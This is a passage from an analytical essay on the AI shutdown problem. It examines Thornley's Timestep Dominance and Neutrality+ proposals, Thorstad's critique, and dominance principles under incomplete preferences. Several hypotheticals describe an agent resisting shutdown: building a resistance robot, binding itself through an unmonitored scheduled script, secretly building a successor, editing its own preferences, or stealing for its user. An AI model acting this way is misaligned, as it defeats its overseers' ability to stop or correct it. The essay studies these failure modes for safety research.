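where l is a run length, p_R(l) and p_A(l) are its probabilities under each option, and u_l is expected utility given that length. The first part is the cost of resisting at each length, which is −1 in the paperclip case. The second is the value of shifting probability towards the longer run, which is +1.6. The driver's mistake is to leave out the second part.

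For an agent that satisfies POST, the second part has no definite value. Subtracting 10 from the utility of every long run would not change the agent's preferences between runs of the same length, but it would change the second part from +1.6 to −6.4, while the first part would stay at −1. Both values of the second part are equally consistent with the agent's preferences.

This is a good answer to the charge that the agent reasons badly by its own standards, as long as the agent lacks the preference. Suppose developers trained an agent to obey Timestep Dominance directly, as Thornley proposed in 2024, and it still preferred longer runs. It would then be in the driver's position, and its preferences would give it a reason to abandon the rule.

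The answer also doesn't make Timestep Dominance an ordinary dominance principle. The paperclip choice, too, can be described using states that the agent's act doesn't affect. The table shows one such description that matches the original probabilities.

| When shutdown comes | Probability | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early either way | 0.1 | 1 paperclip, short run | 0 paperclips, short run |
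| Early only if the agent allows it | 0.8 | 1 paperclip, short run | 2 paperclips, long run |
| Late either way | 0.1 | 3 paperclips, long run | 2 paperclips, long run |

Allow is better in the first and last rows. The agent has no preference in the middle row, which has most of the probability, so statewise dominance doesn't apply. The agent also can't adopt a general policy of ignoring such rows, because that policy leads to the cycle of six options that Thornley uses in deriving POSL. The case for Allow therefore depends on ILPACS, the premise that competent agents don't give anything up to shift probability between things they have no preference between. Someone could consistently accept that the agent has no preference about run length but reject ILPACS and deny that the agent must choose Allow.

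### What the user loses

David Thorstad makes the same objection with a different example in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A tax dodger reasons that he will either be jailed for nonpayment or not. In both cases he would rather have kept his money, so he doesn't pay. Thorstad compares this with the reasoning of agents trained to satisfy POST, which do as well as possible for each length of run and don't consider that they could make the run longer.

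The comparison has the same weakness as the windshield case when used to criticize the agent's rationality, because the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail. Someone with no preference between the two, however pleasant or unpleasant either became, would have no reason to pay for a better chance of freedom. But Thorstad's main complaint is about performance, and it doesn't depend on what the agent prefers.

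He illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two timesteps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more. Standard training often produces an agent that presses the button and collects both available coins. Training for POST produces an agent that randomizes between games of two and five timesteps.

Cullen and colleagues' scores for such agents don't measure the loss. One score measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over lengths, by the formula −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two lengths, it is 1 for an agent that picks each half the time and 0 for one that always picks the same length. The other score, Usefulness, divides the coins an agent collects at each length by the most it could collect at that length, then averages these fractions. Suppose the short game allows one coin and the long game two. An agent that always plays the long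 game and collects both coins has a Usefulness of 1. So does an agent that randomizes evenly and plays each game perfectly, though it averages only 1.5 coins. If the long game allowed 100 coins, the first agent would average 100 and the second 50.5. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit, and that Cullen and colleagues know their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

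Thornley has a partial answer. He expects deployed agents to choose between lotteries that leave the same lengths possible, and so not to randomize over whether to extend a run. But the loss may then be larger. Suppose the short game gives 1 coin and the long game gives 100. Pressing the button costs one coin in either game and raises the chance of the long game from 1% to 99%. A neutral agent never presses, and averages about 2 coins. An agent that always pressed would average about 98, and one that pressed with 50% probability would average about 50.

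Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax. Some of it is unavoidable, because an agent that gives up coins to press the button is doing what the proposal is meant to prevent. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends largely on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown how likely that is. But an agent can also avoid early shutdown by acceptable means. Thornley says that manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resistance, while satisfying the user does not. A neutral agent won't give anything up for a longer run by either route, so it has no reason to behave well merely to avoid being turned off.

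### Recklessness

Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless and gives the example of an agent that wants only to increase its user's bank balance. The agent can earn money legally or steal it. Theft pays slightly more but makes early shutdown very likely.

| Option | Early shutdown | Later shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) | $100 |
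| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) | $3 |

Steal is $1 better at each length, so a neutral agent always steals, even though its user can expect $97 less than if it didn't. Thornley compares such agents to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person might still save for the future, but wouldn't see danger as a reason to turn down a small pleasure.

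In the 2024 post *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley argued that every shutdownable agent must be reckless in this way. Suppose that people are about to shut the agent down. It can choose Focus, which puts all its effort into making money and earns $2 now, or Disable, which spends some of that effort on disabling the shutdown button and earns only $1 now but makes a long run much more likely. Suppose also that Disable has the same payoffs and probabilities as Work, and Focus the same as Steal. A shutdownable agent has to choose Focus. If its preferences depend only on how much money it may make at each timestep and with what probability, it must treat this choice like the one between Work and Steal, so it must also choose Steal.

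The argument is valid, but its premise covers only agents that care about nothing except money and timing. An agent that also disliked theft or tampering with buttons could choose both Focus and Work. The argument shows that payoffs in money alone cannot separate obedient from reckless behavior, and that developers have to make the agent care about something else. It doesn't show that shutdownable agents in general must be reckless. Thornley's later paper doesn't repeat the argument.

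Both sources recommend retraining the agent. Since it allows shutdown, its developers can turn it off and teach it to care about avoiding illegal acts. In Thornley's example, this lowers the value of the theft at the first timestep from 2 to 0. Work is then better than stealing at each length, so a neutral agent chooses Work. The retraining doesn't make the agent any more likely to disable its button, because neither Focus nor Disable involves stealing.

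How well this works depends on the size of the penalty. If retraining attaches a fixed penalty of 2 units to any theft, the agent will still steal whenever theft pays more than $3. In the same situation, an ordinary maximizer with no aversion to theft would refuse to steal for anything up to $99, because it would lose so much by being shut down. The prospect of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent, so only its other preferences can restrain it. Developers would need to teach it separately to avoid fraud, broken promises, dangerous shortcuts and anything else that would normally get an agent shut down. Anyone who wanted the agent to misbehave could exploit a gap in those lessons.

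Thornley adds that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that a reckless agent at least lets people stop it. That is an important advantage when the harm is small or reversible, such as the theft of a dollar that the owner can get back. It is less reassuring if the agent does serious damage in its first timestep, because developers can then prevent a repeat, but retraining the agent doesn't undo the damage.

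### When the length of a run is evidence

The agent can act recklessly because it ignores how likely each run length is. A different problem arises because it works out what to expect by supposing each length in turn. A run's length can be evidence about other things, so supposing that the run will be long may change what the agent expects to achieve in it.

In a case that Thornley calls Evidence of Power, the paperclip agent can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it again makes one paperclip in a short run and three in a long one. If it resists, it makes none in a short run. But if it resisted and still had a long run, it would take this as a sign that it was powerful, and would therefore expect to make 10. Because allowing shutdown is better in a short run and resisting is better in a long one, Neutrality doesn't settle the choice.

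Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting cases of this kind. The cases don't depend on the evidential side of Newcomb's problem. An agent that follows causal decision theory faces them too, because it only has to treat the combination of act and length as evidence, not the act alone.

The agent then needs another rule to choose between the acts. Thornley proposes Neutrality+, under which an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its act changes the probabilities of run lengths. If the agent weights both lengths equally, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent resists.

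Thornley doubts that this will often happen. If the agent allowed shutdown and still had a long run, that would also be good news, because it would suggest that people were willing to let it pursue its goals. Thornley expects this news about people to matter more than news about the agent's own power, since he expects agents to be less sure about people. This seems plausible for an agent whose operators have tested it thoroughly but told it little about their plans, but less so for a new agent that has read a great deal about people and has never tried out its own abilities.

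His second reply is that a long run after feeble resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. He adds a third option, in which the agent resists with few resources. It then has a 0.1001 chance of a long run, in which it expects 11 paperclips. It expects only 10 in a long run after determined resistance, and a short run yields none either way, so Neutrality makes it prefer feeble resistance to determined resistance. But feeble resistance raises its chance of a long run by only 0.0001 compared with allowing shutdown.

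These numbers are hard to reconcile. Suppose that feeble resistance never makes a long run less likely. Then in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases where the agent resists feebly and has a long run, it would have had one without resisting, so a long run is almost no evidence about its power. In those 1,000 cases, it should expect to make about 2 paperclips in the second timestep, as it does when it allows shutdown. To average 11 across all 1,001 cases, it would have to make about 9,000 in the remaining one. Without some such tiny chance of enormous power, determined resistance is better when the run is long, and Neutrality no longer rules it out.

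Thornley's remaining replies are stronger. Evidence of this kind matters less as an agent becomes surer of its own power and of how people will behave, but the loss from resisting remains. People can also increase that loss. In the example, though, resisting improves the long run by 7 paperclips, so Neutrality would rule it out only if the added loss were at least 7 paperclips in a long run. In ordinary cases, a tiny loss is enough.

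### Managing the news

Because Neutrality conditions on length, it can also require an agent to arrange resistance to shutdown in advance. Thornley adapts an example from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. An agent that makes money for its user will earn $1 at each of the first two timesteps, and will see the result of a coin toss at the first. If the coin lands heads, the agent will run for a third timestep but earn nothing in it. If it lands tails, the agent will probably be shut down before the third timestep, but will earn $3 then if it is still running. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the coin lands tails.

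| Result | Total earned | Probability without robot | Probability with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, long run | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, short run | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tails, long run | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A short run gives $2 whether or not the agent builds the robot. Without the robot, the expected total given a long run is (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50. With it, the expected total is (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9, or about $3.33. The robot raises the share of long runs that give $5, without making any of the three results worth more. Even so, if building the robot is free, building it is as good as not building it given a short run and better given a long run, so a neutral agent always builds it.

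This is called managing the news, because the agent arranges to have long runs when the news is good and short ones when it is bad. The same effect makes neutral agents violate Independence, the axiom that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two an agent prefers.

Thornley first points out that the agent must bind itself before it sees how the coin lands. Once the coin has landed tails, the heads result can no longer lower the average for long runs. If resisting then costs $1, allowing shutdown is better by $1 at each length, so the agent allows it.

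The second reply is that binding itself in advance will cost the agent something. Thornley supposes that the robot costs $1, which lowers the expected total to $1 in a short run and about $2.33 in a long one. Not building the robot is then better at both lengths. But $1 is a large cost in this example. The table shows the results at other prices, if Neutrality+ gives both lengths equal weight.

| Cost of the robot | Neutrality | Neutrality+ |
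|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Build | Build |
| Up to about $0.42 | No verdict | Build |
| About $0.42 to $0.83 | No verdict | Don't build |
| Above about $0.83 | Don't build | Don't build |

These thresholds rise with the stakes. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would pay up to about $417 for the robot if it stood to earn $3,000 in the third timestep instead of $3. This seriously limits Thornley's reply. A neutral agent would never pay even a small amount for ordinary resistance, however valuable a longer run would be. But when it can manage the news, it weighs the price against what it stands to gain, much as an expected utility maximizer would. In the 2024 post, Thornley noted that Timestep Dominance doesn't require an agent to pay to manage the news. He hoped to find additional principles that would prevent an agent from doing so, but Neutrality+ prevents it only when the price is high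 enough.

Thornley's third reply is that the agent's recklessness makes it easier to catch. Suppose the agent can build its robot secretly for $1 or openly for $0.50, and building it openly gives a 99% chance of immediate shutdown. The agent builds it openly to save money, because it doesn't care about the higher chance of shutdown, and people catch it. This protection works as long as secrecy costs extra, as it probably would for a physical robot. For a software agent, the cheapest way to bind its future behavior might be a short scheduled script that nobody reads, so the protection depends on how closely people monitor the agent.

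Finally, Thornley argues that an agent able to bind itself secretly and with few resources will mostly just arrange to shut itself down unless the news is very good, which is harmless. The coin-toss case supports this. If the agent arranges for early shutdown on heads, it earns $5 in every long run. Its expected earnings conditional on a long run rise from $2.50 to $5, which is more than it would get with the robot, and adding the robot wouldn't raise them further.

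Such an agent is unlikely to escape control, but it can still serve its user badly. Suppose the agent can earn $1 instead of nothing in the third timestep if the coin lands heads. Arranging for early shutdown on heads still raises the expected total in a long run, now from about $3.33 to $5. But the user's expected total over all runs falls from $2.80 to $2.30, because the agent gives up the extra dollar every time the coin lands heads.

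## What a dominance rule leaves open, and what fills the space

Neutrality stops an agent from sacrificing anything to change when shutdown happens, but it leaves many ordinary decisions open. In Thornley's Exploit or Invest case, an agent can make its user either $1 at the first timestep or $3 at the second. Either way, there is a 1% chance of shutdown before the second timestep.

| Option | Early shutdown (probability 0.01) | Later shutdown (probability 0.99) | Expected total |
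|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 | $2.97 |

Exploit is better if shutdown comes early and Invest is better if it comes later, so neither dominates. An agent that obeys only Neutrality and Maximality chooses at random and averages about $1.99. Even a return of $3 million wouldn't make Invest dominate, because Exploit would still be $1 better if shutdown came early. The same goes for any investment with an upfront cost if the agent thinks shutdown might come before it pays off.

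In a comment on the 2024 post *The Shutdown Problem*, a critic argued that this gap creates a dilemma. An agent with only the preferences that Timestep Dominance requires wouldn't reliably invest, which would cripple it. But if it has further preferences, they may favor resisting shutdown wherever dominance doesn't settle the choice. The critic imagines a paperclip agent that can build a successor openly or in secret. If the agent supposes that it will still be running when the successor is finished, secrecy looks better, because people who knew about the successor would fight it. Building openly therefore doesn't dominate building in secret. Thornley replied, much as in Evidence of Power, that a long run after acting openly would be evidence that people pose less of a threat, which could make openness the better choice. Whoever is right about this case, the rule an agent uses where dominance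 doesn't settle the choice affects its safety as well as its usefulness.

### What avoiding dominated strategies guarantees

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how much dominance settles when payoffs are already numbers. His complete class theorem is about strategies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. Roughly, under Wald's conditions, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some prior, which is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the possible states of the world before observing anything.

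Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a route without knowing whether a bridge is open.

| Route | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Main road | 6 | 6 |
| Riverside road | 7 | 2 |
| Back road | 5 | 4 |

The main road dominates the back road. No single route dominates the riverside road, but tossing a coin between the bridge and the main road does, giving 8 on average if the bridge is open and 3 if it is closed. That leaves the bridge and the main road. If the robot gives probability p to the bridge being open, the bridge route scores 10p on average and the main road scores 6, so the bridge is best when p is above 0.6 and the main road when p is below 0.6. Neither the riverside road nor the back road is best for any p.

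The example has only two states and lets the robot randomize. With infinitely many states, some undominated strategies are limits of strategies that are each optimal for some prior, but are not themselves optimal for any prior.

The theorem guarantees that some prior would justify an undominated choice, but the prior need not be sensible. A robot that is 99% sure that a collapsed bridge is open will take the bridge route, and this choice is undominated. The goal need not be sensible either. If the numbers in the table were counts of parcels dropped in the river, the same two routes would be undominated.

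The theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each state, so it can't show that an agent with preferential gaps must become an expected utility maximizer. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues more broadly that no theorem of this kind states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Some readers replied that such a result follows trivially from the complete class theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states a precise version of the claim and disproves it with a counterexample.

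The same arithmetic shows that Exploit or Invest is missing weights for the short run and the long run. If the short run has a weight of w and the long run has a weight of 1 − w, Exploit scores 1 and Invest scores 3(1 − w), so Invest is better when w is less than two-thirds. Neutrality doesn't supply these weights, so they have to come from somewhere else.

### When uncertainty makes dominance stricter

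Tarsney argues that stochastic dominance needs much less supplementing than this suggests. He proposes it as a complete theory of choice, on which an option is permissible exactly when no alternative stochastically dominates it. The theory gets its strength from what he calls background uncertainty, uncertainty about everything of value that doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

Suppose an agent can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving ten. Considered alone, neither option stochastically dominates the other. But suppose the agent cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much the rest of the world (the background) contributes. Count each life saved as one unit of value, and pick any total x. If the background is between 1 and 10 units short of x, the world reaches x only if the agent takes the gamble and it succeeds. If the background is less than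 1 unit short, the world reaches x unless the agent takes the gamble and it fails. Since success and failure are equally likely, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching x whenever the background is more likely to fall in the nine-unit range than in the one-unit range next to it. If this is true for every x, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure thing.

Whether it is true for every x depends on the shape of the background distribution. If the probability falls off exponentially on both sides of a peak, the gamble dominates once the middle half of the distribution is just over two lives wide. A normal distribution (bell curve) never gives this result, however wide it is, because its tails thin out so quickly that, for low enough totals, the one-unit range is more likely than the nine-unit range below it. Tarsney therefore assumes tails that are exponential or heavier.

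A gamble with a tiny chance of a huge payoff needs far more background uncertainty before it dominates. Suppose an agent can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The gamble's expected number saved is 1,000. But with the same exponential shape, it dominates only if the middle half of the background distribution spans at least about 1.4 million lives, and a larger prize wouldn't lower that figure. Tarsney counts this as an advantage over expected value reasoning, which would require the agent to take such gambles.

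The result depends on several conditions:

- The background is independent of which option the agent chooses and of how that option turns out.
- The option's own payoff and the background payoff add up to the total.
- The background has heavy enough tails and is wide compared with the stakes.
- The agent cares, at least in part, about the total amount of value in the world.

These conditions may not hold for an agent that compares its options separately for each shutdown time. An agent that values only the paperclips it makes itself has no background paperclips to be unsure about. Independence can also fail in cases like Evidence of Power, where what the agent infers from a long run depends on which option it chose.

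Even if every condition holds within each run length, a dominance rule doesn't settle the choice between Exploit and Invest. Suppose the user also has an uncertain amount of other income. Exploit still adds a dollar to it and Invest adds nothing if shutdown comes early, but Invest still adds two dollars more than Exploit if shutdown comes later. Background uncertainty can help an agent compare gambles within one run length, but it doesn't help here because the two run lengths favor different options.

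An agent could settle more choices by ignoring run length and comparing whole lotteries, but Tarsney's result would then work against safety. In the paperclip example, neither allowing nor resisting shutdown stochastically dominates the other. If we add exponential background uncertainty whose middle half is one paperclip wide, resisting stochastically dominates allowing shutdown. An agent that counted paperclips across all run lengths would then have to resist, even if stochastic dominance were its only rule. An agent that satisfies POST avoids this because it doesn't regard two paperclips in a long run as at least as good as one in a short run.

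### Maximizing among the undominated options

In 2024 Thornley suggested that an agent could maximize expected total utility among the lotteries that no alternative timestep-dominates. An agent that follows this rule chooses Invest. But the rule uses the probabilities of different run lengths, which Timestep Dominance was designed to ignore, and combining the two can lead to bad choices. The table adds a third option, Rush, to the paperclip example. An agent that chooses it makes 1.5 paperclips on average at the first timestep and none afterwards.

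| Option | Short run | Long run | Chance of long run | Expected paperclips | Sum of the two run columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Rush | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

When choosing between two options, the agent takes Allow over Resist because Allow dominates. It takes Resist over Rush because neither dominates and Resist has the higher expected total. It takes Rush over Allow for the same reason. Its preferences therefore form a cycle. When all three options are available, the agent prefers another option to each one, so Maximality permits none of them.

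The 2024 post describes a similar threat. A theorem by Audere shows that two conditions lead to cyclic preferences, and both seem necessary for an agent to be shutdownable and useful. Thornley thinks this challenge can be met.

The candidate rule also makes safety fragile, because an advantage of a tenth of a paperclip in one run length would bring back the whole incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose resisting gave 3.1 paperclips in the long run instead of 2. Allow would no longer dominate, because it gives only 3. The agent would then compare expected totals, 2.79 for resisting and 1.2 for allowing, and would resist.

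Neutrality+ instead ranks the options by the sums in the last column, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. Allow comes first, Rush second and Resist third. If resisting gave 3.1 paperclips in the long run, its sum would be 3.1, and the agent would still choose Allow.

### Deriving Neutrality+

The score that Neutrality+ gives to an option X is

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ),

where each X is what the option offers given one of the possible run lengths, and each u is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. An expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the option. Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out.

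Thornley explains how utilities from different lengths can be added up even though the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths. He first assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. This gives the agent a utility function for each length. The functions have no common unit, so nothing yet determines whether a dollar in a short run counts for more than a dollar in a long one.

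A condition that Thornley calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, sets a common unit of utility for short and long runs. Suppose trainers want a dollar to count equally in both. They offer the agent two lotteries, each with an even chance of a short run or a long one. Early pays $1 if the run is short and nothing otherwise. Late pays $1 if the run is long and nothing otherwise. The agent can be indifferent between these lotteries without breaking POSL, because both leave the same lengths possible. If it is indifferent, a dollar has equal utility in short and long runs.

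Random choice between Early and Late could also reflect a preferential gap. To rule that out, trainers have to teach the agent to choose Early every time if the $1 becomes $2, and to choose whichever lottery the change favors after any other improvement or worsening. Thornley proves that, under the two conditions below, one such pair of lotteries fixes the relative scale for all lotteries of those two lengths.

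One is Transitivity, and the other is a weak form of Independence called Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If two lotteries have the same probability distribution over run lengths, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is also indifferent after each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad describes a condition of the same name from Thornley's journal paper as a weakened independence axiom. He notes that some philosophers reject Independence but doesn't challenge the condition himself.

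Exploit or Invest shows how these ideas combine. We assume that utility equals dollars and add two lotteries, Uneven and Even, each with a 50% chance of a short run and a 50% chance of a long one.

| Lottery | Short run | Long run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | $0 | $3 | 3 |
| Uneven | $0 | $2.50 | 2.5 |
| Even | $1.25 | $1.25 | 2.5 |
| Exploit | $1 | $1 | 2 |

Invest is as good as Uneven in a short run and 50 cents better in a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest. The odds of a long run, 99% with Invest and only 50% with Uneven, don't affect this preference, which is why the real odds don't affect the conclusion. Moving from Uneven to Even adds $1.25 to the short run and takes $1.25 from the long one, so by the Ramsey Yardstick the agent is indifferent between them. Even is 25 cents better than Exploit at each length, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Even. By Transitivity,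 it prefers Invest to Exploit.

With more than two lengths, the proof shifts utility between two lengths at a time. The weak independence condition ensures that the rest of the lottery doesn't change the agent's indifference.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the investment returned $1.50 instead of $3. Invest would score 1.5 and Exploit would score 2, so the agent would take the dollar, even though investing would earn the user almost $1.49 on average. With only two lengths, equal weights amount to treating early shutdown as 50% likely when its real chance is 1%.

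Trainers can correct this by changing the scale so that a dollar in a short run counts for one ninety-ninth of a dollar in a long run. The agent will then give up $1 for any return above about $1.01, as a maximizer of the user's expected balance would. Thornley points out that trainers can make the agent behave as if it had any probability distribution over run lengths. The agent can still have accurate beliefs about how its actions change the odds, so developers don't need to instill a false belief that shutdown is impossible.

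But the weights come from training, so news about when shutdown will happen doesn't change them. An agent with the corrected weights that learns it has a 99% chance of being shut down tonight will still give up $1 today for $1.02 tomorrow, even though that $1.02 is worth only about one cent to the user on average. Thornley objects to earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman partly because their agents would invest even when shutdown was very likely to come first. Neutrality+ avoids this only while the trained weights stay close to the real odds. Wald's theorem left the agent's prior open, and under Neutrality+ training sets something that works like a prior over run lengths but can't be updated on new evidence.

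### Complete preferences in deployment

For any set of possible run lengths, Neutrality+ scores every option, so the agent has no gaps in its preferences between options that leave the same lengths possible. Thornley expects the agent to face only such choices in deployment, so its preferences would be complete over the options it actually has.

Dominance is no longer the only restriction on such an agent, because it maximizes a quantity that leaves out the odds of each run length. This makes it more useful and more predictable, since it chooses at random only when options tie. It also has no preferential gaps among the options it meets, so trades can't exploit them.

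The drawback of Neutrality+ is a weaker guarantee against resistance. It still rejects every option that Neutrality rules out, because an option that is worse at some lengths and better at none always has a lower sum. Where neither option dominates, however, the agent weighs gains at one length against losses at another. In the paperclip example, it would resist if resisting gave 4.1 paperclips in a long run, since 4.1 is more than Allow's score of 4. Timestep Dominance alone wouldn't require resistance there, though under Maximality the agent would sometimes resist by chance.

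The derivation also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete within each length. An agent that learned from people with conflicting aims might have gaps within a length too. Neutrality could still apply to some of its choices, but the sum would no longer be defined for all of them.

### Why neutral agents violate Independence

Completing an agent's preferences doesn't make it an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Thornley shows this with three lotteries that produce the same effect as managing the news.

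| Lottery | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 (probability 0.8) | $6 (probability 0.2) |
| Y | $1 (probability 0.2) | $5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | Not possible | $1 (probability 1) |

X and Y are equally good in a short run and X is $1 better in a long run, so a neutral agent prefers X. Now suppose the agent must choose between two coin tosses. Both give Z on heads, but one gives X on tails and the other gives Y. A short run still pays $1 with either toss. The expected total given a long run is (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6, or about $1.83, for the toss with X, and (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or about $2.78, for the toss with Y. The agent therefore prefers the toss with Y. Y makes up a larger share of the long runs than X would, so Z's poor result lowers their average less.

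Independence rules out this reversal, because both arrangements mix in the same lottery in the same proportion. A trader can also exploit it. Suppose the agent follows Neutrality+ with equal weights, considers each trade on its own, and starts with the arrangement that gives X on tails. Before the toss, it will pay 25 cents to replace X with Y, since this raises its score from about 2.83 to about 3.28 even after the fee. If the coin lands tails, it will pay another 25 cents to change Y back to X. It has then spent 50 cents to get the lottery it would have had without trading. If the coin lands heads, it has lost 25 cents for nothing. The trader doesn't need a preferential gap, so an agent with complete preferences can lose money this way too.

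An agent that looks ahead will see that it would swap back, so it will refuse the first trade. It avoids the loss but keeps an arrangement it likes less. If it could change its own preferences before the toss, so that it would keep Y after tails, it would get the arrangement it prefers. This is also a safety problem, because if allowing shutdown leads to X and resisting leads to Y, an agent that has learned to prefer Y will resist.

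Thornley acknowledges the concern and gives much the same replies as for managing the news. Changing its own preferences would use some of the agent's resources, the method that uses the least would probably be visible, and the agent could hardly do better than arrange to be shut down early after all but the very best news.

The example supports the last of these replies. Suppose the agent arranges to shut down early if the coin lands heads, so that Z becomes a short run that pays $1. The poor result no longer affects the average for long runs, which is now $6 with X and $5 with Y. The agent prefers X again and has no reason to make itself resist. But early shutdown after heads must be available and cheap. If the agent can't arrange it, changing its preference between X and Y is still worth up to about 47 cents to it under equal weights, and that figure grows with the sums at stake.

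## Dominance principles that conflict when preferences are incomplete

The common dominance principles are compatible when an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, but some of these principles contradict each other when the agent has preferential gaps, even in choices that don't involve shutdown.

### Hare's two boxes

Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes preferences like those of the ice cream customer. You have no preference between two items, A and B. You prefer A with an extra dollar (A+) to A, and B with an extra dollar (B+) to B, but you have no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A. A fair coin decides which item goes in the left box and which in the right, and you don't see how it lands. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box.

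| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left, with the dollar | A+ | B+ |
| Right | B | A |

Philosophers call this puzzle opaque sweetening. One answer is that you must take the left box. It gives you an even chance of A+ or B+, and the right box an even chance of A or B, so the left box stochastically dominates. This view is called prospectism because it judges options only by their prospects, meaning their possible results and the chances of each.

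The rival view, deferentialism, lets you take either box. If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, between B+ and A. You have no preference in either case, so you know you would have none if you could see the coin. Deferentialists think you may therefore have no preference now. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a more serious example. A rescuer might have no preference between saving one person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. Deferentialism lets the rescuer still have no preference when unsure which person is in which situation.

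In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) list Hare, Ralf Bader and Włodek Rabinowicz among those who reject the state-by-state principle behind deferentialism. Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield accept it. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody (2021) argues that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints.

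### The case for judging by prospects

Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should use stochastic dominance to compare lotteries even when we can't rank all their outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues consider the conflict with stochastic dominance a strong argument against the state-by-state principle, because so many theories of choice accept stochastic dominance. But most of those theories assume complete preferences, under which the two principles never conflict, so their agreement on stochastic dominance doesn't show which principle to keep when preferences are incomplete.

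We can argue more directly by swapping the right box's contents, so that it holds A on heads and B on tails. The left box is then a dollar better in both states. A deferentialist must either deny that the swapped box is exactly as good as the original or give up Transitivity. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that money pumps are a stronger reason to avoid intransitive preferences than incomplete ones, so people who accept incomplete preferences still have a reason to keep Transitivity.

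Francis and Gustafsson question the idea of deferring to a better-informed self. Suppose one ticket pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. You know you would not be indifferent between them if you saw how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent now. So you can't always adopt an attitude you know your informed self would have. Deferentialists need to explain why a lack of preference is different.

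They could say that a state should count only if you prefer one of its results to another. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

If the states are equally likely and only preferences count, G1 beats G2 because of state 1, G2 beats G3 because of state 2, and G3 beats G1 because of state 3. In all the other state-by-state comparisons, there is a preferential gap between the outcomes. A prospectist is indifferent between the three options, since they offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson note that Bader attempted a similar argument, but that the published example doesn't produce a cycle.

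Doody avoids the cycle by claiming only that you *may* choose an option on these grounds, without having to prefer it. This is consistent, but Francis and Gustafsson think Doody's reasons for the permission are also reasons for a preference. They would instead look at what you care about in each outcome. If A is a career in law and B a career as a poet, the two boxes offer the same chances of a fulfilling career, and the left box pays a dollar more on average.

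They also argue for the left box from three premises: Transitivity, the claim that only chances matter in choices without gaps, and the Sure-Thing Principle, under which you should ignore states in which your options give the same result. An example with a third item, C, which you like less than A or B, shows how such premises can be enough. There are three equally likely states, and ABC is an option that gives A in the first state, B in the second and C in the third. You can rank B against C, so ACB is as good as ABC. You can rank A against C, so CAB is as good as ACB. Swapping B and C again gives BAC, which is as good as CAB. By Transitivity, ABC is as good as BAC. Both give C in the third state, so you can ignore that state and conclude that it doesn't matter which of two equally likely states gives A and which gives B.

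This derivation doesn't work for a POST agent if A is a short run and B is a long one. The agent would have to rank C against both, but it only ranks trajectories of the same length, and C can't be the same length as both. The premises can therefore settle the question for a person whose preferences have limited gaps, but not for an agent whose gaps are unlimited.

### Lederman's Negative Dominance

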